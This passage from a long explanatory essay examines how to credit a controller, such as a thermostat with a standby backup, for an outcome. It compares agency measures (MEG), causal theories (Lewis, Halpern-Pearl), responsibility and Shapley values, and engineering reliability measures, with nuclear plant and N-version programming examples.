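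MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that can go left or right to look for cheese. If it always goes towards the cheese, a policy that always does so predicts it perfectly, and the score is ln 1 − ln ½ ≈ 0.69 nats. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the score is 0.19. If it chooses at random, the score is zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, because the goal is just as useful for predicting its behaviour. A thermostat with its wires crossed would also get the maximum score, although the paper notes that such systems could be given a negative sign.

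Suppose that each night the room needs either high or low heat, with equal chances, and that A always selects the right setting. If A selected the wrong one, B would correct it with probability *q*. The right setting therefore has an expected utility of 1 and the wrong one *q*. For any *q* below 1, a policy's expected utility rises with how often it selects the right setting, so the policy that always selects it has the highest. That policy predicts A perfectly, so A scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats whether *q* is 0, 0.5 or 0.99. If *q* is exactly 1, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of them is to toss a coin, which predicts A no better than chance, so A scores zero.

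| Chance that B corrects a wrong setting | Value of a wrong setting | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 nats |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.69 nats |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.69 nats |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

The score drops suddenly because, as before, MEG does not depend on the scale of the utilities. MacDermott and colleagues prove that multiplying all the utilities by a nonzero number or adding a constant to them leaves MEG unchanged. B shrinks the utility gap between a right and a wrong setting from 1 to 1 − *q*, which is only a change of scale unless *q* is 1 and the gap disappears. In practice, one could not measure the drop, because no finite number of nights would distinguish a B that corrects every error from one that misses one in a trillion. Yet A's score depends entirely on which B is present.

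The paper also proves that a system scores zero if there is no causal path from its decisions to the utility. As stated, this does not cover a perfect backup, because A's setting affects the room and B has to undo the effect. But the proof works by showing that all policies have the same expected utility, which is also true when *q* is 1, so A scores zero then too.

In these calculations, B reacts to A's wrong settings. The standby in the heated room reacts only when A has stopped working, so it wouldn't correct a wrong setting, and A would keep its full score even if B could replace it perfectly. MEG changes what A does while keeping A in place, so it doesn't measure what would happen without A.

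Suppose B can switch its heater on or off, and running it while A works would do no harm. B's choice then matters only on the one night in 100 when A has failed, so B's score is 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007 nats. This is a hundredth of A's score, which fits how much heating each does, whereas the two got equal credit in the removal test. But if running both heaters would overheat the room, B must also stay off on the other 99 nights, and its score is the full 0.69 nats.

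An imperfect backup can lower A's score if it makes some alternatives as good as what A does. Suppose A has four settings and always uses the third, the only one that works without help. The score is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If B makes the second setting work equally well, we can no longer predict from the goal which of the two A will use, and the score falls to ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues found something similar in a small simulated world where an agent walks to a goal beside a cliff while gusts of wind push it off course. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, 21.4 when it was two, 16.8 when it was three and 18.9 when it was four. They attribute the general decline to success being weaker evidence of deliberate optimization when more policies succeed.

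When an algorithm instead searched for the goal that best predicted the agent, the score stayed between about 32 and 35, because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this well. The same search would restore A's 1.39 nats if it could include the reading on B's meter, because it would find the goal "the room is warm and B is off". This goal is close to "the room is warm because of A" and has the same weakness. As the paper warns, every policy without randomness is as goal-directed as possible towards its own actions, so the result depends on which variables we include.

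MEG developed from an earlier test in *Discovering Agents* (2023) by Zachary Kenton and colleagues. As MacDermott and colleagues describe it, that test counts a system as an agent if it adapts to changes in how its environment works, for example when its actions start to have different effects. An ordinary thermostat would fail because, if we rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold.

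A learning thermostat could pass Kenton's test, but a backup might prevent it. Suppose that A revises its program after bad mornings, and we swap its high and low settings. In a room with no backup, A would have some bad mornings and learn to use the settings the other way round. If B corrected every wrong setting, A would have no bad mornings to learn from and would keep its old program. The same device would then count as an agent in the first room but not in the second. MacDermott and colleagues object for a different reason: the test requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and the same mouse counts as an agent or not depending on how one draws the diagram. But they admit that their own measure describes behaviour only in the circumstances a system normally meets, and they suggest combining it with deliberate changes of the kind Kenton's test uses.

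### Whole systems and single parts

Flint avoids the problem by not scoring A at all. *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting conditions towards a much smaller set of target conditions, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The room with both controllers is one such system, and B makes it more robust because the room will still reach the target if A breaks. Filan says in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that he thinks this definition also handles his Go player well. Flint compares asking which part does the optimizing to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

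The comparison suits two controllers that work at the same time better than a controller and its standby, because on an ordinary night A supplies the room's heat and B is off. Flint's concept of retargetability can distinguish A from B. A system is retargetable if a very small change to it would give it a different target. Turning A's dial changes the room's temperature, whereas turning B's does nothing on 99 nights in 100. If both controllers worked at the same time, the room would stay close to whichever setting was higher, because a heater cannot cool it. Retargetability shows which device sets the temperature, but not how to divide the credit for a warm room.

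A reader of Flint's essay adapted his definition to test single objects. Under this version, an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task. A passes in the unheated room but fails in a room that already has B, because that room is an optimizing system before A arrives. The reader also proposed scoring an object by how fast and how robustly the system reaches its target, which would give A a small score beside B. Flint replied that an object should also be able to solve the task in a reasonably broad range of environments. This helps A much more, since A would pass in every unheated room we tried. But the test then measures A's capability, because the result no longer depends on which house A is in.

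Altair's method of changing one region at a time misses both controllers. He also suggests that some kind of binary search might work, but if we scramble half of the house at a time, we will find the controllers only if they are in the same half. If A is upstairs and B is in the cellar, the room stays warm whichever half we scramble, so the search finds neither.

Changing regions in pairs would find A and B, but a house divided into 1,000 regions has 499,500 pairs. Altair also points out that changing many things at once can create something new, such as a kind of asteroid, that destroys the optimizer. In the house, if the scrambling bursts a water pipe, the room may go cold even though we touched neither controller.

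### Is the baseline a fact or a choice?

In the table below, a perfect backup is one that leaves nothing for A to improve.

| Measure or test | A without a backup | A with an imperfect backup | A with a perfect backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in success rate | 98 points | 1 point | 0 |
| Share of remaining bad mornings prevented | 99% | 99% | Undefined |
| Yudkowsky's measure, per good morning | 7 bits | 0.0145 bits | 0 |
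| Garrabrant's measure | 6.5 bits | 0.05 bits | 0 |
| Freezing A in a steady draught, both controllers working | 4.6 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Freezing A in a steady draught, B on standby | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats | 4.6 nats |
| MEG, where B corrects wrong settings | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 0 |
| Does adding A create an optimizing system? | Yes | No | No |
| Does changing one region at a time locate A? | Yes | No | No |
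| Flint's definition | Scores the whole room | Scores the whole room | Scores the whole room |

Whether the low scores are mistakes depends partly on what a baseline is, and commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagree about this. One finds it strange that learning how a system works should make its results count as less optimized, and thinks that on Yudkowsky's definition nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. Another replies that the results stop being surprising only if we assume the optimizer is present, whereas we apply the measure by assuming it is absent.

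The heated room example supports the reply. For someone who knows exactly what B would do each night, the baseline chance of a good morning is 1 on the 99 nights in 100 when B would have succeeded, so A scores zero. On the other night the baseline chance is 0, and A's score is infinite if it succeeds. Complete knowledge therefore concentrates A's credit on the few nights when A was needed, rather than removing it.

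Another commenter objects that choosing the default probabilities is the whole problem. A taco should count for more in a desert than in Berkeley because it is harder to get one there, but to say how much more, we must already know how hard it is to get one in each place. The commenter wants optimization to be a fact about the world and is uneasy with a measure that depends on someone's beliefs. One answer in the discussion uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. On this view, a system undergoes optimization when its state becomes simpler by this measure. That might give the room an objective score, since its temperature record becomes a nearly flat line. But the line is equally flat whichever controller does the heating, so we could not learn anything about A in particular from the score.

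Others think that every measure needs a counterfactual baseline, and that attempts to do without one only hide it. The measures that kept A's score high are good evidence for this. When we freeze A, the baseline is a controller that repeats A's recorded output. For MEG, it is a controller that selects its settings at random, so the score depends on how many settings we count. If only one setting is right, a perfect A scores 0.69 nats when we describe its heater as having two settings and 2.77 nats when we divide the dial into 16.

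Someone who dislikes talk of imaginary worlds can actually carry out the removal. The results would be facts about the house, and two honest experimenters should get the same figures if they first agree on whether to unplug B as well.

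## Causal theories and credit-sharing rules for redundant causes

If A ran all night, most people would say A is why the room was warm this morning. Under the but-for test, the standard check courts use for such claims, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This is a removal test applied to a single occasion, and A fails it because B would have taken over.

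Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, illustrates the problem with two people who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is equally accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Suzy's rock plainly broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without her. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to repair the but-for test so that it counts her throw as a cause, and their repairs differ in how they treat A. We assume for now that both controllers work whenever the room needs them.

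### Chains of dependence

In David Lewis's 1973 theory, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. It is also a cause if a chain of events leads from it to the outcome and each event in the chain depends on the one before. To judge what would have happened, Lewis compares possible worlds by how similar they are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

In the heated room, the chain runs from A switching on, to hot air from A's heater reaching the room, to the warm morning. The hot air depends on A, because without A nothing would have come out of A's heater. The warm morning depends on the hot air, because if a blocked duct had kept that air out, A would still have been running, B's switch would have detected a live controller, and the room would have gone cold. Both links hold, so A caused the warm morning even though the morning did not depend on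 A directly.

The argument works only if we do not reason backwards. Following Lewis, we suppose that the hot air is missing and leave everything before it as it was. We therefore cannot conclude that A must have been dead and that B would have taken over.

Suppose instead that B has no connection to A, only its own thermometer, and starts whenever the room is about to fall below 18 °C. If the duct were blocked, the room would cool, B would start, and the morning would be warm anyway. The same is true of every other step between A and the warm room, so the chain of dependence always breaks before it reaches the outcome. Philosophers call this late preemption, because only the outcome itself cuts off the backup. The usual example is Billy's rock, which fails to break the bottle only because the bottle is already broken. This arrangement is common among controllers, since any backup that senses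 the target quantity directly, such as a second thermostat on the wall, stays idle only because the target has already been reached.

Lewis later proposed that one event causes another if changing when or how the first happens would change when or how the second happens. A passes this test because the room's temperature follows A's dial, not B's. But A passes only if the outcome is described precisely. Turning A's dial from 20 to 21 °C changes the temperature, but the room is on target either way.

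### Holding the backup switched off

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead use equations to describe how each variable depends on the others. The heated room has four variables: whether A is running, whether B is ready, whether B is running, and whether the room is warm. B runs if it is ready and A is not running, and the room is warm if either of them runs.

Halpern and Pearl published their original definition in 2001, and Halpern's modified version of 2015 is simpler. To find out whether A caused the warm room under the modified definition, we go through these steps:

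1. Check that A was in fact running and the room was in fact warm.
2. Choose any other variables and hold them at the values they actually had.
3. Turn A off and see whether the room goes cold.
4. If the room goes cold only when we change several things together, treat the smallest such set as the cause and each member as part of a cause.

B was not running last night, so we may hold it fixed as off. If we then turn A off, nothing heats the room, so A is a cause. B's readiness is not a cause, because with A running the room would have been warm whether or not B was ready. The method also works when B has its own thermometer, a case where Lewis's chains failed, and it gives the right answer for Suzy if we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Fischer's rule against adding triggering events that never happened led to the same step, removing A while keeping B's switch open.

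The original definition also lets us give other variables values that they did not have, for example by unplugging B, and then check whether the warmth depends on A. Without a further condition, the idle standby B would count as a cause too, because the warmth depends on B's readiness if we imagine A off. Halpern and Pearl therefore require the supposed cause to be enough for the outcome in the imagined situation, even after we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values. B fails this condition because, with A off and B put back to its actual state of not running, the room is cold although B is ready.

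Both definitions therefore count A, and not B, as a cause in the standby case. They disagree when two heaters run at once and either would suffice, a structure researchers also find among the components of language models. The original definition lets us imagine B off. The warmth then depends on A, so A is a cause, and by the same argument so is B. The modified definition lets us hold B only at its actual value, which is on, so the room stays warm without A. We have to turn off both heaters to make the room cold, so the pair is the cause and each heater is only part of it. Halpern sees merit in both results. Calling each heater a cause matches ordinary speech, but the modified definition can distinguish cases where either heater would suffice from cases where the room needs both.

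Andreas and Guenther (2022) object that the counterfactual treatment of backups gives wrong results for switches. For example, a valve might send hot water to a radiator through either a left or a right pipe. Last night it was set to the right, and the room was warm. If we hold the left pipe empty, as it actually was, and turn the valve to the left, no water arrives and the room goes cold. The valve's setting then counts as a cause of the warm room, although the other setting would have warmed it just as well.

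Halpern handles a similar case, about a train and two tracks that rejoin, by excluding imagined situations that are less normal than what actually happened. This would exclude a situation in which a valve is open to an empty pipe. But it could also undermine the conclusion that A was a cause, which we reached by imagining that A had failed and that B, though ready and working, did not start. If we exclude that situation as abnormal too, then under the modified definition we can make the room cold only by disabling both controllers, and A is only part of a cause.

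### Degrees of responsibility

Calling A a cause leaves open whether it had one backup or ten. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* extends the original definition of cause with a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the supposed cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

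Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Five of the winner's supporters would have to change sides before any one remaining vote decided the result, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner would be decisive, so each supporter would score 1. Similarly, if *n* heaters all run at once, we must turn off *n* − 1 of them before the warmth depends on the last one, so each scores 1/*n*. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the score to measure fault tolerance, since a component that scores 1/3 belongs to a system that can survive two simultaneous failures.

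A backup on standby makes the score harder to settle. Holding B off changes nothing, because B was already off, so *k* is 0 and A scores 1, as it would with no backup. Chockler and Halpern get the same result for Suzy when their model records whose rock hits. But they add that the imagined situation may be unreasonable, because Billy's perfectly accurate throw misses in it. If we rule that situation out, we have to stop Billy from throwing, which is one change, and Suzy scores 1/2. In the heated room, we would have to unplug B, and A would also score 1/2. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Suzy's score in this case depends on a ranking function, which orders situations by how surprising they would be.

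For the modified definition, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give a score of 1/*k*, where *k* is now the number of variables in the cause plus the number we hold fixed, including any held at their actual values. With a standby, the cause is A alone and we hold one variable fixed, so A scores 1/2. When both heaters run, the cause contains two variables and we hold nothing fixed, so each heater also scores 1/2. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) restates Chockler and Halpern's formula with a similar count, which would lower A's score in the standby case from 1 to 1/2.

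The right count depends on what the score is for. A score of 1 is wrong as a measure of fault tolerance, because the room would stay warm if A failed. It seems better as an answer to which device heated the room last night, since B contributed no heat.

The difference can be large. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) argues that existing definitions do not fully account for how each agent's choices depend on what has already happened. Holding B off after A has died is a simple case of this, because B is programmed to start then. In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting the definitions for this fault and a related one changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method for assigning them.

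So far we have assumed that B always works. If B would instead fail on one night in 100, and we do not know which, Chockler and Halpern would average A's responsibility over the possibilities. They call this average the degree of blame, though "credit" fits better here because a warm room is a good outcome. If A scores 1/2 when B would have worked and 1 when it would not, the average is 0.99 × ½ + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505. The removal test gives A only 0.01, the chance that removing A would leave the room cold.

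### Dividing the total

Another way to assign credit is to divide the controllers' combined gain among them. With the original success rates, this gain is about 0.992, and the removal test leaves most of it unassigned.

The Shapley value, from the branch of mathematics called cooperative game theory, assigns all of it. Imagine installing the controllers one at a time and crediting each with the improvement it makes when it arrives, its marginal contribution, which is also what economists try to estimate for a firm. A controller's Shapley value is the average of these credits over every possible order. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is the chance of a good morning with the set of controllers *S* installed, controller *i* receives

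Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other controllers, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Two controllers can be ordered in only two ways. A adds about 0.982 if it comes first and 0.0099 if it comes after B, so its average is 0.496. B's average is the same. Over 10,000 nights, the two would split the 9,921 additional good mornings equally.

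The Banzhaf value also averages marginal contributions, but it gives equal weight to every set of the other controllers instead of every order. With *n* controllers, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets. For two controllers the result is again 0.496, but for more the two rules can give different values. Suppose there are *n* perfect controllers, any one of which suffices, and the room is always cold without them. A controller adds something only if no other is present. It comes first in 1/*n* of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/*n*. Only one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets is empty, so its Banzhaf value is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For ten controllers these values are 1/10 and 1/512. The ten Banzhaf values add up to only about 0.02, so most of the credit is again unassigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that researchers often use both rules to define degrees of blame and responsibility.

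Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to measure the good they do should use the Shapley value instead of counterfactual impact, because counterfactual impact gives strange results when several people contribute to one outcome. The impacts can add up to far too little, as in the heated room, or to too much, when every contribution is necessary. If A were the room's only controller, removing either its sensor or its heater would lose about 98 points, so the two parts would have a combined impact of about 196 points, twice the total gain.

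Shapley values always add up to the total value produced. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Shapley values* adds that equal contributors get equal credit and that the order in which they join makes no difference. It also recommends using the values to avoid counting the same impact twice.

But a fair division of credit can be a bad guide to what to do next. Suppose a charity can install one controller, either in a house with three tenants that already has B or in a house with one tenant and no heating. Counting each tenant's good mornings separately, the charity's Shapley credit is 3 × 0.496, or about 1.49 per night, in the first house and 0.98 in the second. If it went by Shapley credit, the charity would choose the first house, where the controller would add only 0.03 good mornings per night. It could avoid this mistake by treating B as part of the surroundings because B is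 already there, which amounts to using counterfactual impact.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A flood has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You can be one of the four, or you can go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place. Dividing the hundred lives among four rescuers credits you with 25, which is more than ten. The Shapley value credits you with 20, because the fifth person also gets a share. Parfit holds that you should save the ten, since the miners will live either way.

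Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if that act, considered by itself, harms no one. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter can escape blame by pointing out that the man would have died anyway. Parfit limits the set to the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes bystanders.

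This is close to Halpern's requirement that a cause contain nothing unnecessary, and joint removal is a way to find such a set. Joint removal works well for two heaters that both run. For heater A and its standby, it finds the right set but does not show that only A heated the room, because the room gets cold only if we disable both.

### Counting backups and choosing variables

With ten perfect, idle standbys in the house, A comes first in only one of every 11 installation orders, so its Shapley share falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Each standby also gets 1/11, although A still does all the heating. The table assumes that every controller is perfect and that the model records which ones are running. The responsibility scores use the counts from Chockler and Halpern's original paper and from Alechina and colleagues.

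| Rule | A with one standby | The idle standby | Each of two running heaters | A with ten standbys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility, original definition | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Responsibility, modified definition | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/1,024 |

Shapley and Banzhaf values depend only on how well each combination of controllers performs, so whether a heater is working or idle doesn't affect its share. They also depend on what we count as one device. If a manufacturer puts the ten standbys in one casing and we treat it as a single device, A's Shapley share goes back up to 1/2. The modified definition of responsibility has the same weakness. A scores 1/11 if we have to hold ten separate standbys off, but 1/2 if the model has one variable for whether any backup is running.

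Choosing different variables can also change the verdict on what caused the warmth, even if nothing in the house changes. If we leave out whether B is running and record only that it is ready, a standby looks the same as a heater that is already on, and B gets the same credit as A. If two heaters both run, each is part of a cause under the modified definition. But we could add a variable for "B is running without A" and say that the room is warm if A runs or if this new statement is true. The statement was false last night. If we hold it false and turn A off, the room goes cold, so A becomes a cause by itself and B is no longer even part of one.

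Halpern gives the same example with lightning and an arsonist's match, and regards the result as a merit of his definition. Including that variable shows that we care whether A in particular produced the warmth. This is reasonable for someone who already has a question in mind, but less helpful for an investigator who hoped the theory would determine how to divide the credit, because all these variables describe real facts about the house.

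The result also depends on which options the model gives each variable. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) describes a man who dies after Jane gives him half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If the model allows Julie to have given nothing, the modified definition makes Julie the only cause. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane becomes part of the cause, although both women acted as before. Similarly, whether a weak heater shares the credit with a strong one could depend on whether the strong one's dial has an "off" position. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done instead.

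Even trying every combination of removals may not identify the right model. Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, describe a private who charges when a general and a major both order it. In their simplest diagram, either order is a sufficient cause. In another, the general's order overrides the major's, and only the general is a cause. In both diagrams, the private charges if at least one officer orders it, so silencing one officer or both would not show which is correct. But if the general had shouted "retreat", the private would have obeyed despite the major. An experimenter can run the same kind of test on two heating controllers by turning their dials, as in Flint's idea of retargetability.

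### Why watching is not enough

All these methods require someone to intervene or to know what an intervention would do. Correlating how hard A works with how warm the room is, without intervening, is a poor substitute, and it gets worse the better A is.

A burns a lot of fuel on a freezing night and little on a mild one, and the room is at 20 °C on both. An observer who did not understand thermostats would find that fuel use correlates with cold weather and that indoor temperature correlates with neither, and might conclude that heating has no effect on the room. Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat, after Milton Friedman, who compared a central bank to a thermostat. If the bank adjusts the money supply skilfully enough to keep inflation steady, the money supply will seem unrelated to inflation.

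Many methods for inferring causes from data assume faithfulness, which means roughly that causal links leave correlations. More exactly, variables are uncorrelated only where the structure of the causal diagram requires it. The usual defence of the assumption is that two influences would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, replies that controllers cancel influences on purpose. He simulated one that keeps adjusting its output until a variable returns to its target, while a random disturbance pushes the variable about. These were the correlations:

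| Pair | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's output and the variable it controls | Yes | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and the controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and the controller's output | No | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats any correlation below about 0.05 in these simulations as indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation is therefore between two variables with no direct link, since the disturbance affects the controller only through the controlled variable. Neither more data nor small changes to the controller would help.

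Measuring the disturbance helps only if we measure nearly all of it. In the simulation, the controlled variable is the sum of the output and the disturbance, so with perfect measurements that sum correlates perfectly with the variable. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unmeasured, the correlation fell to 0.13. The controller had made the variable so steady that even the unmeasured part of the disturbance was much larger than the variable's own remaining variation.

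In *When to Expect Violations of Causal Faithfulness and Why It Matters* (2013), the philosopher Holly Andersen argues that such cases should be common in living things, because evolution has produced many mechanisms that hold a quantity steady. She adds that a near-cancellation can mislead a researcher as badly as an exact one.

A standby can even look harmful. With the original success rates, A fails on about 100 nights in 10,000, and B keeps the room warm on 99 of them. The log would show a warm room after all 9,900 nights when B was not used and after 99 of the 100 nights when it was. An observer who compared only these figures could conclude that B makes the room cold.

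Interventions can also mislead. In one of Kennaway's examples, someone puts a candle near a thermostat and the rest of the room gets colder, because the thermostat senses the candle's heat and turns down the furnace. To force a controlled variable to a chosen value, an experimenter must overpower the controller, which may then behave in ways it never does in normal use.

Kennaway describes a gentler test, in which we disturb the variable slightly and see whether it moves much less than expected. If it does, something is probably opposing the disturbance, and we look for whatever else changes at the same time. Opening a window, which earlier distinguished A from a bottle cap, identifies A without removing anything. B's heater stays off however often we open the window, so we learn nothing about how well B would take over.

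## Reliability calculations and failure records for machines with backups

Engineers who build systems with backups need to know how much each part matters, for example to decide which pump to inspect most often. They use standard formulas called importance measures, and for a part with a backup these formulas can give opposite answers. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, covers six of them and warns that the literature does not always define them consistently. Three are enough to show the disagreement:

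- Birnbaum importance is the chance that the system works if the part works, minus the chance that it works if the part has failed.
- Risk achievement worth is the chance that the system fails if the part has failed, divided by its ordinary chance of failing.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the system's chance of failure that comes from combinations of failures that include the part.

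In the heated room, each controller fails on 1% of nights. Suppose the failures are independent and the room is cold only when both controllers fail. The probability that the room is warm is 1 if A works and 0.99 if A has failed, so A's Birnbaum importance is the difference, 0.01. The room is cold on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of all nights, but on 0.01 of the nights when A has failed, so A's risk achievement worth is the ratio, 100. A's Fussell-Vesely importance is 1, the highest possible, because the room is never cold unless A fails.

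Birnbaum importance is slightly higher than the removal test's result of 0.0099 because it compares a failed A with a perfect one, while the removal test compares no A with the real one.

| Measure | A alone | A with B | A with B and a third controller like them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Risk achievement worth | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 1 | 1 | 1 |

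By the second and third measures, A matters just as much with two backups as with none. Removing A makes warm mornings only 1% rarer but cold ones 100 times as common, so whether it "changes little" depends on whether we count successes or failures. Either way, 99 more mornings in 10,000 are cold, so the ratio adds no information about what A is worth to the tenants. It is more useful to someone who has already decided how many failures to tolerate, because it shows how far past that limit the house would be without A.

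### Ranking the equipment in a nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2004) adopted a rule that lets nuclear plants rank their equipment by safety significance and exempt the least significant equipment from certain special requirements. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that analysts commonly use the Fussell-Vesely measure and risk achievement worth for such rankings, and only occasionally use Birnbaum importance. Birnbaum importance is the closest of the three to the removal test.

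The NRC's *RG 1.201*, a guide to applying the rule, refers to a method by NEI, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The method starts from a model of everything that could damage the reactor core. A part is a candidate for the safety-significant category if it exceeds any of three thresholds:

- a total Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005
- a risk achievement worth of 2
- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a common-cause failure, in which one event disables the part together with others.

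The NRC's July 2026 proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, does not list a change to this ranking among its major provisions.

A's risk achievement worth of 100 is far above the threshold of 2, but a part with a backup can fall below the threshold when other causes add to the total risk. The measure divides the total risk without the part by the total risk with it, and both totals include every way the plant can suffer core damage. Suppose a window in the heated room blows open on 1% of nights and chills the room whatever the heaters do. The room is then cold on about 1.01% of nights with both controllers and 1.99% without A. A's risk achievement worth falls to 1.97, just below the threshold, although its Fussell-Vesely importance of about 0.0099 would still qualify it for the list. NEI warns of a similar effect in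 plants where a pessimistic estimate of flooding dominates the total, which can mask the importance of parts unrelated to floods. Analysts should therefore calculate the measures a second time without the flood.

In NEI's worked example, a valve has two others like it. Losing that valve alone multiplies the risk by 1.7, too little to qualify. A common cause that prevents all three from opening multiplies it by 54, so all three qualify. The common-cause test is a kind of joint removal, and its threshold is higher than the one for single parts because it measures the loss of two or more parts at once.

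If a part stays below every threshold, analysts still have to vary their assumptions, for instance by raising the probability of every common-cause failure to the top of its plausible range. If a safety-related part ranks low even then, they must explain why, and NEI suggests "excess redundancy" as one explanation. The record can therefore show whether a part ranks low because it does nothing important or because other parts would do its job if it failed.

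### When one event disables both controllers

The simplest way to calculate the effect of common causes is the beta-factor model, in which a fixed share of each part's failures, β, also disables its backup. Suppose that β is 5%, so that of the 1% of nights on which A fails, 0.05% are nights when a power surge or something similar disables both controllers. On the other 0.95%, A fails for reasons of its own, and the same is true of B. The chance that both fail is then about

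0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.00059,

or 0.059% of nights. This is about six times the figure for independent failures, and most of it comes from the shared cause. A third controller would reduce it only to about 0.050%, and no number of further controllers could bring it below that, because the surge disables them all.

If we unplug A on a random night, B still fails with its usual probability of 1%. But if we come home and find that A has failed, whatever stopped A may have stopped B too, and B has failed in about 5.9% of such cases. A removal test therefore makes B look about one-sixth as likely to fail as it is on the nights when the house needs it. A's own result doesn't reveal the problem either. Its impact is only slightly smaller, at 0.94 percentage points instead of 0.99, even though the pair fails six times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

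The same ambiguity affects risk achievement worth. The ratio is 0.01/0.00059, or about 17, if "A has failed" means that we unplugged A, but it is still 100 if it means that we found A dead.

Engineers estimate shares like β from failure records. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes a related method as one of the most widely adopted. The method uses the ratio between independent and common-cause failures in past data, and the NRC maintains a database to support it. Such data are least helpful for causes that have not yet produced a failure.

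In the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, a tsunami disabled many backups at once, according to a 2015 report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency. An earthquake cut the power lines to the plant, and the emergency diesel generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, seawater from the tsunami disabled most of the generators. It also flooded the switchgear that distributed their power, so even some generators that stayed dry could not supply the reactors. At Units 1 and 2, it disabled the batteries too. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 kept running and helped to save Units 5 and 6, but the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Switching off any single generator on a dry day would not have revealed this danger, because the others would have stayed dry.

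### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software backups have a common cause of failure, since identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes. N-version programming is an attempt to avoid this. Several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The predicted gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

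Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million new inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

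Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures were independent, we would expect only about 126 such inputs, given the versions' individual failure rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Copying between neighbours doesn't explain the shared faults, because they turned up at both universities, which are on opposite sides of the country.

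In one case, the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. In a test on random inputs, the first version would have looked like an excellent backup for the second, because the fault affected only about 0.02% of them, but it would have been useless on all 37 inputs where the fault stopped the second version.

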